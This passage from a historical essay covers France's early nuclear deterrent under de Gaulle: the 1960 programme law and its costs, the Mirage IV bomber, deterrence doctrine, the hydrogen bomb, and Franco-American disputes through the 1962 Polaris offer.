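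When that debate took place on 22 November, General Lauris Norstad, NATO's commander in Europe, had just proposed a pool of atomic weapons in which all fifteen allies would have a say. This gave the critics a new argument, and several deputies asked why France could not wait a few weeks to explore the proposal. According to the Assemblée nationale's record, Debré replied that if a nation does not do what it can for itself, no other nation does it on its behalf.

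The prospect of peace in Algeria probably did more to save the bill than Debré did. Eugène Claudius-Petit, a centrist who had signed the October motion, fully agreed with the military case against the force. But in a speech on 4 November, de Gaulle had pointed towards a negotiated peace in Algeria, and Claudius-Petit was not willing to obstruct him by bringing down his government. The second motion failed too. The Senate rejected the bill again before the end of the month, and on 6 December the bill passed automatically after its third reading in the Assembly. Theatrum Belli's *Les lois de programmation militaire à travers les âges* dates the law to 8 December.

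The French nuclear force thus got its first long-term budget without either chamber voting for it. The Communists also opposed it, but without much energy. Pincé (2020), in *La construction politique du consensus nucléaire français*, describes their speeches against this law and its 1964 successor as little more than the minimum expected of them, because the party found it awkward to condemn the French bomb while defending the Soviet one.

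### What the force was supposed to cost

The fullest figures come from Maroselli (1960), a senator who doubted the whole project. His *Rapport fait au nom de la Commission des Finances* estimated that the nuclear force would cost about 5 billion new francs over the five years, or roughly $1 billion at about 20 American cents to the new franc. TIME reported $1.3 billion, perhaps because it counted everything the law authorised, including payments due after 1964.

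The force would cost an average of a billion new francs a year. Measured against the plans for 1961, that would be 17 per cent of spending on military equipment, 6 per cent of the military budget and 1.6 per cent of the state budget. It would also be about a third of one per cent of French national output, which was then somewhat above 300 billion new francs a year.

Maroselli's tables also allow a rough yearly series. The force's money came from a section of the defence budget common to all the services, and the law's payments in that section add up to 4.76 billion francs, close to his total.

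| Year | Planned payments, common section (million new francs) | All planned equipment payments (million new francs) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 427 | 5,893 | 7% |
| 1961 | 877 | 6,127 | 14% |
| 1962 | 1,129 | 6,399 | 18% |
| 1963 | 1,141 | 6,365 | 18% |
| 1964 | 1,184 | 6,438 | 18% |

These figures are from plans made in November 1960, not records of what France spent, and they cover only the cheaper half of a programme that ran to 1970. Maroselli expected missile work to cost 770 million francs in the first five years and about 4 billion in the next five. The armed forces minister promised to fit this into a budget of the same size by ending production of the early atomic weapons and cutting troop numbers.

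The burden on the economy looks light, but the rest of the armed forces bore a heavier one. The total equipment budget was to grow by only 9 per cent in five years, while spending on equipment outside the programme law fell from 5.1 billion francs in 1960 to about 4.1 billion. The army was already in poor shape. France was supposed to keep fourteen divisions in Germany for NATO but had two, neither fully equipped, mainly because the rest of the army was in Algeria. Maroselli feared that French forces in Germany might stay in that state for ten years. He also complained that the bill contained "absolutely nothing" for civil defence, although a single hydrogen bomb could destroy an entire French department.

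His colleague Marcel Pellenc objected to the spending on other grounds. France had to build schools and housing and find work for more than 300,000 extra people a year, and he doubted that a bomb was the best use of the money. France could pay for the force without ruin, but whether it was worth the tanks, ships and schools the same money could have bought depended on whether it would deter anyone.

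### The Mirage IV

The first part of the force was a bomber, the Mirage IV. The aircraft company Dassault made it by enlarging its Mirage III fighter by about half, which was the quickest way to get a strategic bomber. The Mirage IV carried two men and a single 60-kiloton plutonium bomb, partly sunk into its belly, and could fly at more than twice the speed of sound. The first ones went on alert in October 1964. France ordered 62 to keep about 50 ready.

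The Mirage IV's weak point was range. Moscow is about 1,200 miles from the West German border and about 1,700 from Mont-de-Marsan in the south-west, the only base France had announced. According to Patterson, a Mirage IV with extra fuel tanks could fly 1,550 miles in total. Refuelling in the air from tankers bought from the United States raised this to nearly 3,000 miles at high altitude. But the bomber would have to fly low to get past modern defences, which burns far more fuel. Patterson estimated that a refuelled Mirage IV flying a third of its mission at low level could cover about 1,800 miles, enough to reach Moscow but not to return.

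The French knew this. The general commanding NATO's forces in Central Europe told the senators that the aircraft's range was "a bit short" and blamed the air force for not asking for more. Richard Peet, an American lawyer writing in Air & Space Forces Magazine in 1964, conceded that the Mirage IV was virtually a one-way weapon but was less troubled by this, since there would probably be no French base to return to after a nuclear war.

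### How large did the force have to be?

Fifty bombers were very few compared with the American and Soviet forces. The argument that they might be enough came mainly from General Gallois. Once the Soviet Union could destroy American cities with hydrogen bombs and long-range missiles, he reasoned, no Soviet leader would believe that an American president would sacrifice those cities for Paris. A state without its own nuclear weapons would then have to give way to one that had them.

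In the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle volume, the historian Jenny Raflik-Grenouilleau finds that French policy in these years rested on the same idea, that a country can share neither the risk of nuclear war nor the decision to start one.

To argue that a small force would be enough, Gallois relied on what became known as proportional deterrence, the idea that an attacker weighs what it stands to gain against what it stands to lose. Peet illustrates this by supposing that the Soviet Union might accept the loss of twenty million people and a third of its industry if it could eliminate the United States. It would never accept such losses for France, a much smaller prize. The French force therefore only had to be able to do more damage than the conquest of France was worth, even if it could not match the Soviet force or destroy the Soviet Union.

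The doctrine also led France to aim openly at cities, beginning with Moscow and Leningrad, because destroying Soviet missiles would have taken a large and accurate force. Gallois went as far as to suggest that if Hungary had been able to inflict destruction equal to three Hiroshimas on the Soviet Union in November 1956, Moscow would probably have negotiated instead of crushing the uprising.

Peet defined a deterrent's credibility as its destructive power multiplied by the will to use it, so that it has none if either is zero. He rated de Gaulle's will highly and thought that any doubts concerned the weapons. He may have overestimated the will. If the Soviet army invaded, a French president who destroyed Moscow would be inviting the destruction of France, and might well prefer defeat. Gallois's point that no one commits suicide for an ally is convincing, but a leader may be reluctant to do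 so for his own country too. Gallois would have answered that the attacker cannot be sure of this reluctance, and that with cities at stake a moderate chance of retaliation is enough to deter him.

The opposition in parliament concentrated on whether the force could survive an enemy's first strike, as a deterrent must. Georges Lombard, a deputy who had not backed the October motion, argued in the November debate that it could not. He said that Soviet missiles could destroy the bombers on their airfields, and that very few of those that took off would get past the thousands of Soviet jet fighters and anti-aircraft missiles. The Socialist René Schmitt added that the aircraft would be obsolete before it went into production, and called the plan an atomic Maginot Line, after the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

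A small, vulnerable force might be worse than none, because it gives an enemy a reason to strike first. Maroselli reported the view that a single airfield could get an entire department destroyed. He wrote that if the strike force drew the lightning, France should at least equip itself with a lightning rod, by which he meant civil defence. De Gaulle later used the same image to argue for the bomb, saying in April 1964 that a France without it would attract the lightning after throwing away the lightning rod.

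Jacques Soufflet, one of the few senators on the finance committee to defend the bill, answered the military objection by saying that even if only ten of the fifty aircraft reached their targets, they would destroy the equivalent of ten French departments. He was assuming one hydrogen bomb per department, but the Mirage IV carried atomic bombs, and by his own estimate an atomic bomb would destroy only an arrondissement, a subdivision of a department. Ten bombs would also be enough for only half of the twenty cities that Gallois had originally thought necessary.

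To make its bombers harder to destroy, the air force planned, according to Peet, to keep twelve in the air at all times, with twelve more ready to take off in four minutes and another twelve in forty-five. The rest would be in maintenance. It would scatter the aircraft over many airfields, in concrete shelters that could withstand anything but a direct nuclear hit. If the plan worked, a surprise attack could not destroy the whole force. But the twelve bombers in the air, minus those shot down on the way, would probably deliver fewer than the ten bombs in Soufflet's example.

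Patterson, an American air force officer, concluded in 1966 that the Mirage IVs could not deter the Soviet Union as the doctrine required because they were too few, had too short a range, and could not get through the defences. He thought they still mattered because a French attack might set off an American one. A Soviet planner would have to consider that possibility however few French bombers survived, so the force could be more of a deterrent than one would expect from its size. Part of its effect would then depend on the American arsenal, which Gallois had told France not to count on.

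The French government always regarded the bombers as a stopgap. It planned to put missiles in underground silos in the late 1960s, and then in submarines, which an enemy could not easily find. The submarines, the first of which went on patrol in January 1972, were the only fully satisfactory answer to the objection that an enemy could destroy the force before France used it. They needed enriched uranium for their reactors and, eventually, hydrogen warheads for their missiles.

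### Pierrelatte and the hydrogen bomb

France built its enrichment plant at Pierrelatte, upstream from Marcoule in the Rhône valley. The plant used gaseous diffusion, and French engineers had to develop the porous barriers themselves. The first of its four stages raised the share of uranium-235 to 2 per cent, and the other three raised it step by step to about 90 per cent. Only the first stage was working when Patterson was writing in the spring of 1966, but the whole plant was running a year later.

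On 24 August 1968 France exploded its first hydrogen bomb, at Fangataufa atoll in the Pacific. It yielded 2.6 megatons, nearly forty times as much as Gerboise Bleue, the first French atomic test. France had taken longer to move from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb than any of the four countries that did so before it.

| Country | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Time between them |
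|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7 years 4 months |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6 years 3 months |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5 years 1 month |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2 years 8 months |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8 years 6 months |

The dates depend a little on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Peet counts a Soviet test of August 1953, which got only part of its power from fusion, so by that count the Soviet Union took four years. France comes last either way. China tested its first atomic bomb more than four years after France but tested a hydrogen bomb fourteen months before it.

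Peet blamed the delay on a shortage of enriched uranium. The French design needed it, and the United States would not sell it for weapons, though Goldschmidt had asked John McCone for it in April 1960. France therefore had to wait for Pierrelatte, and this is the clearest case of exclusion slowing France down. But uranium was only part of the problem. French physicists did not settle on a workable design until 1967, with the help of a British hint, and by then Pierrelatte was producing. If McCone had agreed to sell the uranium, France would have had the material years before it had a workable design. The shortage may still have slowed the physicists indirectly, since there was less reason to hurry a design that nobody could build.

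American design information would have solved both problems, and Britain was receiving it from 1958. But that information doesn't explain why Britain took only five years to go from its first atomic test to a hydrogen bomb, while France took eight and a half. Britain exploded its hydrogen bomb in November 1957, before Congress changed the law, when the McMahon Act still kept American weapon designs from the British too. Britain's advantages were a team that included veterans of Los Alamos and a government that had given the hydrogen bomb priority since 1954. The CEA spent the early 1960s turning its first device into a bomb for the Mirage IV and designing a more powerful plutonium warhead for the land-based missiles. Some of the three-and-a-half-year difference therefore came from France's exclusion from Los Alamos during the war, and some from its own priorities.

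The programme's main expenses are easier to identify than its total cost. Patterson thought that with American technology and enriched uranium France would probably not have needed three of the most expensive parts of the effort: Pierrelatte, its own hydrogen bomb programme and the Pacific test centre, which had been under construction since 1962. The test centre is less certain, because France was also losing its Saharan sites to Algerian independence and would have needed somewhere else to test. However, Britain was able to use the American site in Nevada from 1962, and France might have done so on the same terms.

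Even without exclusion, France would have paid for Marcoule and the Mirage IV, which it had begun before the 1958 amendment. Exclusion made the programme's second generation of weapons slower and more expensive to develop, but it did not create the first. In 1960, Maroselli wondered whether France's "present political isolation" was shutting it out of the most modern weapons. He thought a mistaken policy had led to second-best technology, though he did not hold Washington solely responsible.

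## What did de Gaulle ask of Washington and London from 1958 to 1962, and what was he refused?

French officials asked the Americans for bomb material and technical help, as Goldschmidt did in April 1960, but de Gaulle himself mostly asked for a say in when the United States would use its nuclear weapons and for control over any it kept in France. He raised both with John Foster Dulles in Paris on 5 July 1958, about a month after taking office, and his terms changed little in the next four years.

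According to the State Department record, Dulles accepted that day that allies might doubt whether Washington would use nuclear weapons to save them. In addition to training and submarine engines, he offered to look for an arrangement under which NATO would use the weapons at once after a major attack on French or American forces in Europe, without waiting for a political decision in the United States. He admitted that his government had not yet worked out the details. He hoped that if the allies trusted such a system, they would not each feel compelled to build a bomb, though he said that France's own programme was for France to decide.

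De Gaulle was willing to take American weapons, or American help in making French ones, because either would save money. But he insisted that any warhead in France be under French responsibility, with the Americans taking part in its control. Dulles had roughly the reverse in mind. De Gaulle also wanted France to help direct Western strategy "at the summit" with the United States and Britain, although he said this needed no treaty. Dulles's view on this was not far from his. He thought the smaller allies would resent a formal group of leading powers but saw no reason why one should not exist in practice.

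They had also discussed Lebanon, whose president was facing a revolt. Dulles said it would be best if nobody intervened, and de Gaulle warned that if the Americans and British did, France would too. Ten days later the United States landed marines in Lebanon without consulting Paris. In August China began shelling islands held by Taiwan, and the United States sent warships to the area. France could thus have been drawn into a world war over islands in which it had no interest.

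### The memorandum of 17 September 1958

De Gaulle cited both crises in the memorandum he sent to Eisenhower and Macmillan, *Lettre et mémorandum du général de Gaulle au général Eisenhower* (1958). He wrote that the allies shared the risks but not the decisions, and that NATO covered only the North Atlantic, while France had responsibilities in Africa, the Indian Ocean and the Pacific. He added that the allies had in effect left world strategy to Washington because they expected the American nuclear monopoly to last, but that monopoly had ended.

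He therefore proposed a new organisation, above NATO, to which France would belong directly. It would make joint decisions on political questions that affected world security. It would also draw up plans for military action, "notably" for the use of nuclear weapons, and carry them out if necessary. Regional commands for the Arctic, the Atlantic, the Pacific and the Indian Ocean would come under it. He asked for talks in Washington between the three governments, beginning with their ambassadors and the Standing Group, NATO's committee of American, British and French officers.

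People soon called this a proposal for a three-power "directorate", though *De Gaulle's NATO Policy in Perspective* (1967) points out that de Gaulle did not use the word. He did not ask for weapon designs or uranium. He threatened that without such an organisation, France would not develop its part in NATO any further and might call for a revision of the treaty.

The other allies soon heard of the memorandum and disliked it. Adenauer had stayed at de Gaulle's country house a few days before it went out and had heard nothing about it. Italy's ambassador complained to Eisenhower. Spaak, NATO's secretary general, told the American ambassador that he shared the views in *Letter From Secretary of State Dulles to Secretary General*, and drafted a reply that kept the discussion within the existing treaty. On 20 October Eisenhower replied politely to de Gaulle that the alliance should keep adapting,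 but that it could not give other members the impression that three governments were deciding their fate without them.

Eisenhower's objection was real, but he did not stress another obstacle, which was that a joint decision on the use of nuclear weapons would give France a veto over the American arsenal. De Gaulle was asking for more than Britain had. Washington had agreed in 1952 that any use of its bases in Britain would be a joint decision, but this gave London no say over American weapons elsewhere.

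In *This was de Gaulle* (1994), a memoir by his information minister, Peyrefitte, de Gaulle says that he had been looking for a way out of NATO and had deliberately asked for too much, certain that the Americans would refuse. This is good evidence, but Peyrefitte joined the government only in 1962, when the request had already failed and de Gaulle had an obvious reason to present the failure as a plan.

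De Gaulle's conduct suggests that he was at least partly serious. He had privately asked Dulles for much the same thing before any quarrel began, and he kept asking for two years. In May 1959 Douglas Dillon, the acting secretary of state, listed the same demands in *Memorandum From Acting Secretary of State Dillon to President Eisenhower* and conceded that the United States was "unwilling or unable" to meet them fully. Dillon doubted that any letter would satisfy de Gaulle, but feared that a flat refusal would push him into drastic steps. De Gaulle would probably have accepted a seat if Eisenhower had offered one. He had also worded his own memorandum so that a refusal would leave him free to loosen France's ties with NATO, and he began to do so within six months.

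### Consultation without a veto

Eisenhower tried to give de Gaulle some of what he wanted without the formal organisation. Early in 1959 Dulles told Eisenhower that de Gaulle resented being in effect under American control through NATO while American forces remained independent. Dulles hoped that three-power talks might help (Dulles, 1959, *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles*). American, British and French diplomats then met in Washington to discuss the Far East and Africa.

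Eisenhower went further when he visited Paris in September 1959. He promised that, except in a surprise attack, he would never start a nuclear war without consulting his principal allies. He was willing to set up three-power staff committees on particular problems, and he offered de Gaulle the same direct communications link that Macmillan had. But according to the State Department record, he would not make the arrangements formal, because that would cause trouble with the other allies.

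De Gaulle treated the promise as a first step. In October he wrote to Eisenhower that France could reach an arrangement on storing American warheads once the three governments agreed that launching a nuclear war "anywhere in the world" required a joint decision. Eisenhower could promise to consult France, but no American president was likely to give France a veto, and de Gaulle did not think consultation was enough when France's survival was at stake.

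In August 1960 de Gaulle proposed that he, Eisenhower and Macmillan meet in September to work out a joint plan for dealing with world problems and reorganising the alliance. The Americans and British were already coordinating their replies to him. Eisenhower had told Macmillan that his previous reply, *Letter From President Eisenhower to President de Gaulle*, reflected the views of Macmillan and the British foreign secretary. Eisenhower answered the new proposal by saying that such meetings would be valuable, but he worried that they might provoke the Russians and offend the other allies. The three leaders did not meet that September.

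The French also offered full cooperation in NATO in return for Polaris missiles without warheads, according to the Wilson Center's *Memorandum of Conversation, 'Nuclear Sharing'* (1960). Senior American officials discussed the offer on 24 August, but Washington did not take it up. If the offer had de Gaulle's approval, he was not yet set on leaving NATO's military structure.

### American warheads on French soil

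By 1959 the United States had seven squadrons of fighter-bombers at bases in France, but France would not allow their nuclear warheads into the country. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles that April, raised the matter with Debré, the French prime minister. Debré told him that de Gaulle could not agree until the Americans settled three other problems. De Gaulle wanted the three-power organisation, support for the French position in Algeria, and nuclear equality with the other powers.

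Herter reported this to Eisenhower in May. The two agreed that none of it had any logical connection with the squadrons, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, from the State Department's published diplomatic record. Eisenhower blamed de Gaulle's personality, describing him as a cross between Napoleon and Joan of Arc, but also had some sympathy for him. He complained that Congress had "handcuffed" the government with senseless limits that put it in an awkward position with an ally it needed, when it had shared its secrets freely with Britain.

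De Gaulle did see a connection, which he set out on 25 May in *Letter From President de Gaulle to President Eisenhower*. He expressed only regret that American secrecy forced France to discover everything for itself at great cost. He objected much more strongly to the American right to decide alone on nuclear war, since a war begun by either side would expose France to immediate destruction. Until France had a part in that decision, it would not let anyone store nuclear weapons on its territory unless France had "complete and permanent control" over them.

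In practice, this position was tougher than the one he had taken with Dulles, when he had been willing to let the Americans share control. It also shows that American control of the warheads at American bases mattered most to him. If Congress had given France weapon designs in 1959, France would have saved a great deal of money, but an American general would still have commanded those warheads.

American politicians were angry, and TIME reported that Senator Henry Jackson called the French demands "blackmail". It also listed other grievances, including de Gaulle's refusal to provide launching sites for American medium-range missiles. That summer General Norstad decided to move the aircraft to West Germany and Britain. De Gaulle had kept the warheads out of France but gained no control over them.

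De Gaulle was more flexible about French troops abroad. In 1958 he had wanted France to be responsible for warheads in West Germany as well, but under the training agreement of July 1961, French units there prepared to use American warheads that stayed in American custody. When President Kennedy asked Congress to let the agreement take effect quickly, he praised de Gaulle's firmness over Berlin, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's record. The compromise gave French forces in Germany access to nuclear weapons years before France could supply its own, without changing de Gaulle's rule about French soil.

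### The submarine reactor

The quarrel over warheads also damaged France's more promising effort to obtain an American submarine reactor. France had wanted one since the NATO meeting of December 1957, and de Gaulle took Dulles's offer of July 1958 as a commitment. France needed the help because its own submarine project, the Q 244, was failing. Engineers had begun it in 1954 with a reactor that ran on natural uranium and heavy water, because France had no enriched uranium. Such a reactor is very bulky for a submarine.

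Since the 1958 amendment did not require "substantial progress" towards a bomb for this kind of help, the decision lay largely with the administration and Congress. The Americans first reviewed French security. According to an AEC report reproduced by ICAAD, the AEC told the French that any further step had to wait for the results. France agreed to run the project through its defence ministry, whose security the Americans had approved, instead of through the CEA. By March 1959 White House staff thought the project could go ahead within two weeks.

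But two men stood in the way, according to the Office of the Historian's *Paper Prepared in the White House* (1959). Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the American navy's reactor programme, believed that the nuclear submarine was the last major American secret and should not be shared. Senator Anderson, who had tightened the 1958 amendment, took up Rickover's argument in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In the same month de Gaulle withdrew the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO's wartime command. White House staff noted that the withdrawal was no legal obstacle to the reactor but would add to the committee's distrust.

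In April McCone told Herter that most of the AEC's commissioners already opposed a classified reactor agreement, even though the French defence ministry's security now seemed adequate. He expected a majority to accept the sale of fuel alone. Livingston Merchant, a senior diplomat, said he had blamed the delays on bureaucracy, law and security when talking to the French, but was confident they "got the point" about the fleet. According to the State Department record, Herter and McCone finally agreed to proceed with the fuel sale and leave the reactor for later.

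Herter then told the French that the fleet withdrawal had ruined any chance of persuading Congress. Eisenhower saw no connection between a submarine and NATO's command structure. The withdrawal certainly made the reactor proposal harder to defend, but Rickover, Anderson and most of the commissioners had other reasons to oppose it and might well have stopped it anyway.

The agreement of 7 May 1959 gave France enriched uranium for a land-based prototype, but no reactor or design. Britain's agreement of July 1958, reproduced by the United Nations (1959), provided much more. It allowed Britain to buy a complete propulsion plant, the information to make more, and replacement fuel for ten years.

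Still, the uranium was useful to France. ARCEA/GAENA's *Fiche argumentaire ABE 01* (2025), a paper by retired CEA staff, records that the French prototype started up on American fuel in 1964, before Pierrelatte could produce highly enriched uranium. Fayet and Lozier (2023) credit the American fuel, along with a new type of reactor, with making it possible to launch *Le Redoutable*, the first French missile submarine, in 1967. French engineers were denied reactor designs and had to develop their own, but the uranium that the United States sold France helped it build missile submarines, which would be the hardest part of its force to destroy.

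### Would the United States fight for Europe?

Extended deterrence is a nuclear power's promise to use its nuclear weapons, if necessary, to defend an ally. The American promise was easy to believe in the early 1950s, when Soviet bombers could do only limited damage to the United States. Sputnik changed this in October 1957, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a warhead to America.

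Dulles had raised the problem himself in July 1958. He expected the Soviet Union to have a few intercontinental missiles within about a year. He was sure the United States would use its strategic forces rather than let the Soviet Union conquer the world bit by bit, but he told de Gaulle that American intentions mattered less than what allies and enemies believed about them. De Gaulle replied that it hardly mattered which superpower was ahead so long as each could destroy the other.

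De Gaulle made his case in public on 3 November 1959, in a speech to officers at the École militaire calling for a "striking force". He said that the defence of France had to be French, and that any war France had to fight had to be its own. He declared that NATO's system of integration had had its day. His argument rested partly on Soviet missiles, but he also believed that a government that left its country's defence to others would lose its authority at home, and that its officers would lose their sense of responsibility.

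A week later de Gaulle told journalists how the American guarantee might fail. He suggested that the two superpowers might agree to divide the world, or might fight a war in which they spared each other's territory while Moscow wiped out Western Europe and Washington wiped out Central Europe. Herter found the passage offensive and drafted a blunt protest. Eisenhower softened it slightly by removing the words "most unpalatable to me", but asked for an assurance that de Gaulle did not put the United States on the same moral level as the Soviet Union.

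De Gaulle answered that he did not doubt Eisenhower or his government, but that a nuclear force would take many years to build and nobody could predict American policy that far ahead. The United States had stayed out of the First World War until 1917, and had entered the Second when Germany had already occupied France for eighteen months. He said France had to plan for unknown dangers as well as for its current allies.

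This is more persuasive than his picture of two superpowers dividing the world, because it does not require anyone to act in bad faith. A treaty or a promise would not easily resolve it either, since a later president could interpret either as he liked. But in May de Gaulle had worried that the United States might drag France into a nuclear war, and in November that it might not fight for France at all. A veto would have helped only with the first fear. Only a French force could offer some protection if the Americans stayed out, so the French programme would probably have continued even if Washington had accepted the memorandum in full.

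Eisenhower could offer little help with that programme. When the two presidents were alone in September 1959, he called the American atomic law a mistake and said it defied common sense that France could get help only after spending large sums and exploding its own bomb. According to the State Department record, de Gaulle replied that he "was not asking for anything". The law was stricter than Eisenhower had described. When France exploded its own bombs the next year, McCone told the CEA that two tests did not qualify France for help.

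### The American debate of 1962

John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, began with a stricter policy than Eisenhower's. He wanted central control over the West's nuclear decisions, and his government decided that spring not to help France acquire a nuclear force. According to a much-repeated account, when Kennedy visited Paris at the end of May, de Gaulle asked him whether an American president would trade New York for Paris.

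The policy came under pressure early in 1962. American troops in Europe were spending dollars that the French government could exchange for American gold, and the Defense Department wanted France to buy American arms to offset that spending. In March General Gaston Lavaud, who ran French arms procurement, went to Washington with a list of possible purchases, some of which would help the nuclear force.

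Several officials favoured selling it, including General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, and James Gavin, the ambassador in Paris. They argued that France would build the force anyway, so refusing only made it more expensive and the French more resentful. Help might persuade de Gaulle to cooperate in NATO, and it would leave France more money for its army. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, reportedly told Kennedy that the payments problem alone would justify sharing nuclear technology.

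Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, led the opposition to nuclear aid for France. He and his allies argued that West Germany would ask for the same help, which would then be harder to refuse, and that other allied governments would conclude that defying Washington brought rewards. They also doubted that de Gaulle would give anything in return, since he wanted a national force precisely to avoid depending on others.

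On 16 April Kennedy met Rusk, McNamara and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, and kept the ban on nuclear help. Those who favoured aid were right that refusing it would not stop the French programme. Whether aid would have secured French cooperation is harder to judge. The French offer of August 1960 suggests that some people in Paris were willing to bargain. But de Gaulle had told Dulles that he would not accept weapons whose use depended on an American order, and any bargain that satisfied Congress would probably have included a condition close to that.

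The United States did not apply the ban very consistently. It refused France some aircraft navigation equipment because the equipment might help deliver nuclear weapons, yet in 1962 it agreed to sell the tankers that the Mirage IV needed to reach Moscow.

McNamara defended central control in public on 16 June 1962, in a speech at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor. He had given NATO ministers a secret version in Athens the month before. If nuclear war came, he said, the United States would aim first at the enemy's military forces, not at cities. It would keep enough weapons in reserve to destroy Soviet cities, which would give the Soviet Union a reason to spare American and European ones. This required one authority to choose the targets. A separate French attack on Moscow could bring retaliation against Western cities just as Washington was trying to limit the war.

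He then called small, independent nuclear forces "dangerous, expensive, prone to obsolescence, and lacking in credibility as a deterrent". He argued that using such a force against a major power's cities would be suicide, and that using it against military targets would make hardly any difference. A week later he explained that he had not meant Britain, whose bombers operated as part of the alliance's plans, which left France as the target of his criticism.

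The criticism of the weapons was fair, and French deputies had made much of it themselves in 1960. But McNamara's plan gave de Gaulle new grounds for doubt. If the Americans meant to fight a nuclear war in stages and spare cities for as long as possible, the early stages would probably be fought in Europe. "Dangerous" and "lacking in credibility" were also in some tension, because a force that could upset American plans by striking Moscow was one that Soviet planners had to take seriously too. McNamara could reply that leaders sometimes carry out threats that nobody believed. Gallois thought a small force was useful because of this possibility.

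In October 1962, four months after the speech, the Kennedy administration announced that it would sell France a nuclear-powered attack submarine. *Atom Sub for France*, on Papers Past, reports that the New York Times presented the sale as fulfilling the 1958 promise. TIME put the price at $63 million and said the sale would help slow the loss of American gold. Chet Holifield, who chaired the Joint Committee, objected to giving secrets to countries with unstable politics and questionable security. Herter and McCone had shelved the reactor in 1959, and this sale did not go through either.

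The Cuban missile crisis tested Eisenhower's promise of consultation in the same month. Kennedy decided to impose a naval blockade on Cuba and sent Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, to tell de Gaulle on 22 October. De Gaulle asked whether Acheson had come to consult him or to inform him, and Acheson admitted he had come to inform him. De Gaulle immediately supported the blockade. Macmillan had heard about it only a day earlier, after Kennedy had made up his mind.

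## Why did de Gaulle refuse Polaris after Nassau?

Two months after the Cuban crisis, Kennedy offered de Gaulle Polaris, an American missile that submarines fire from underwater. De Gaulle publicly refused it on 14 January 1963. The offer followed a dispute between Washington and London over the American decision to cancel Skybolt, a missile Britain had been counting on to keep its bombers useful. Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, from 18 to 21 December 1962 and asked for Polaris instead.

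### What Britain received

*Communiqué of John F. Kennedy and Harold Macmillan on nuclear defence systems* (1962) set out the bargain. The United States would supply Polaris missiles "on a continuing basis", and Britain would build the submarines and make the warheads. Britain would also assign the submarines to NATO, with targets drawn from NATO's plans, and the United States would contribute at least equal forces.

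The Nassau agreement let Britain withdraw its Polaris submarines from NATO command if the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake. The clause did not define those interests, require Britain to consult anyone, or explain how command would pass from NATO to Britain. According to TIME's *The Allies*, Conservative members of parliament wondered about this "small type" and asked who would really decide on a withdrawal if British interests conflicted with American policy.

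The statement was even less clear about the NATO force that the submarines were to join. It could have meant a force in which each country kept its own ships and crews and assigned them to a NATO commander, or one whose ships had crews from several countries and could not be taken home by any member. The Kennedy administration later called the first kind "multinational" and the second "multilateral", as TIME's *World* explains. The Nassau statement used only "multilateral". It gave such a force as the purpose of supplying Polaris, but the British submarines it described sounded entirely national.

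Macmillan interpreted the Nassau agreement as leaving Britain in ultimate control of its nuclear weapons. He told the House of Commons that the British deterrent was, for broad purposes, part of the alliance, but that every sovereign state kept the right to use its own weapons in extreme need. Hansard's *Prime Minister and President de Gaulle* records that he had explained the same position to de Gaulle.

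### What Kennedy offered France

On 20 December, before the Nassau conference ended, Kennedy wrote to de Gaulle and offered him Polaris on "similar" terms. American officials explained that the terms could not be "identical" without drastic changes in US law, according to TIME's *France*. Missiles without warheads were exactly what Britain wanted, but France could do very little with them because its own warheads weighed 1,543 pounds, twice what Polaris could carry. France would almost certainly need American help to make its warheads smaller, and it would also need help designing the submarines.

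Like France, Britain had no missile submarines in 1962, but under its 1958 agreement with the United States it could get American help with both reactors and warheads. It could therefore accept the missile and supply the submarines and warheads. Kennedy offered both countries the same missile, but it was far more useful to Britain because of this help.

Kennedy knew that France was in a different position. On 29 December he lunched alone with Hervé Alphand, the French ambassador, aboard his yacht at Palm Beach. Alphand reported to the French foreign minister, in *Letter from Hervé Alphand to Maurice Couve de Murville* (1962), that Kennedy called the proposal an "opening", a framework he hoped France would discuss. The crews would be wholly French. If France's paramount interests were in danger, they would follow only French orders, and they would not have to rely on foreign radio systems.

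Kennedy gave the example of France or Britain acting alone, as at Suez, and being threatened with missiles by the Soviet Union. He said they could then decide to use Polaris against Moscow or Kiev rather than give in to blackmail. The example was surprising because the United States had helped to end the Suez operation in 1956, and its president was now suggesting that American missiles might protect a similar one.

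France would also remain free to build other nuclear weapons, though Kennedy admitted that it probably could not afford both programmes at once. He said it was hard to tell when French industry could produce a hydrogen warhead that would fit Polaris. He knew that France was not asking for help, but Alphand had the impression that the American refusal to cooperate "could change". Kennedy did not promise this, and he could not have delivered it without Congress.

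In his written answer, de Gaulle neither accepted nor refused the proposal. TIME reported that he called it "interesting and important", said that the technical details needed close study, and reminded Kennedy of France's "national imperatives".

### The press conference of 14 January 1963

De Gaulle gave his real answer to the Polaris offer before about eight hundred journalists at the Élysée palace. Courrière (1963) broadcast long extracts on the radio that evening in *Conférence de presse de Charles De Gaulle*. De Gaulle began with the principle that France meant to have its own national defence. He accepted that France could not fight a major modern war alone and needed its allies. But he argued that a great people also had to keep control of itself and keep the means to protect that control, because "alliances have no absolute virtue".

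De Gaulle then returned to his old doubt about the American guarantee. Nobody in the world, he said, "and in particular nobody in America", could tell whether, when or how far the United States would use nuclear weapons to defend Europe. He was careful to praise Kennedy's firmness over Cuba and to call American weapons the essential guarantee of world peace, but he said they did not cover every danger to France.

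De Gaulle's first objection to the offer itself was practical: he said it would not be useful to buy Polaris missiles when France had "neither the submarines to launch them nor the thermonuclear warheads to arm them". France would have both one day, he said, but this would take a long time because the war and the German occupation had set the country back. He questioned what Polaris would be worth by then, when France would probably have missiles of its own.

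De Gaulle was mostly right that France lacked the submarines and warheads to use Polaris. France did not test a hydrogen bomb until 1968 or send a missile submarine on patrol until 1972. Even then, its submarine missiles carried a large fission warhead because the hydrogen warhead was not ready, so a hydrogen warhead was less essential than he suggested. But in 1963 France had no warhead of any kind light enough for Polaris.

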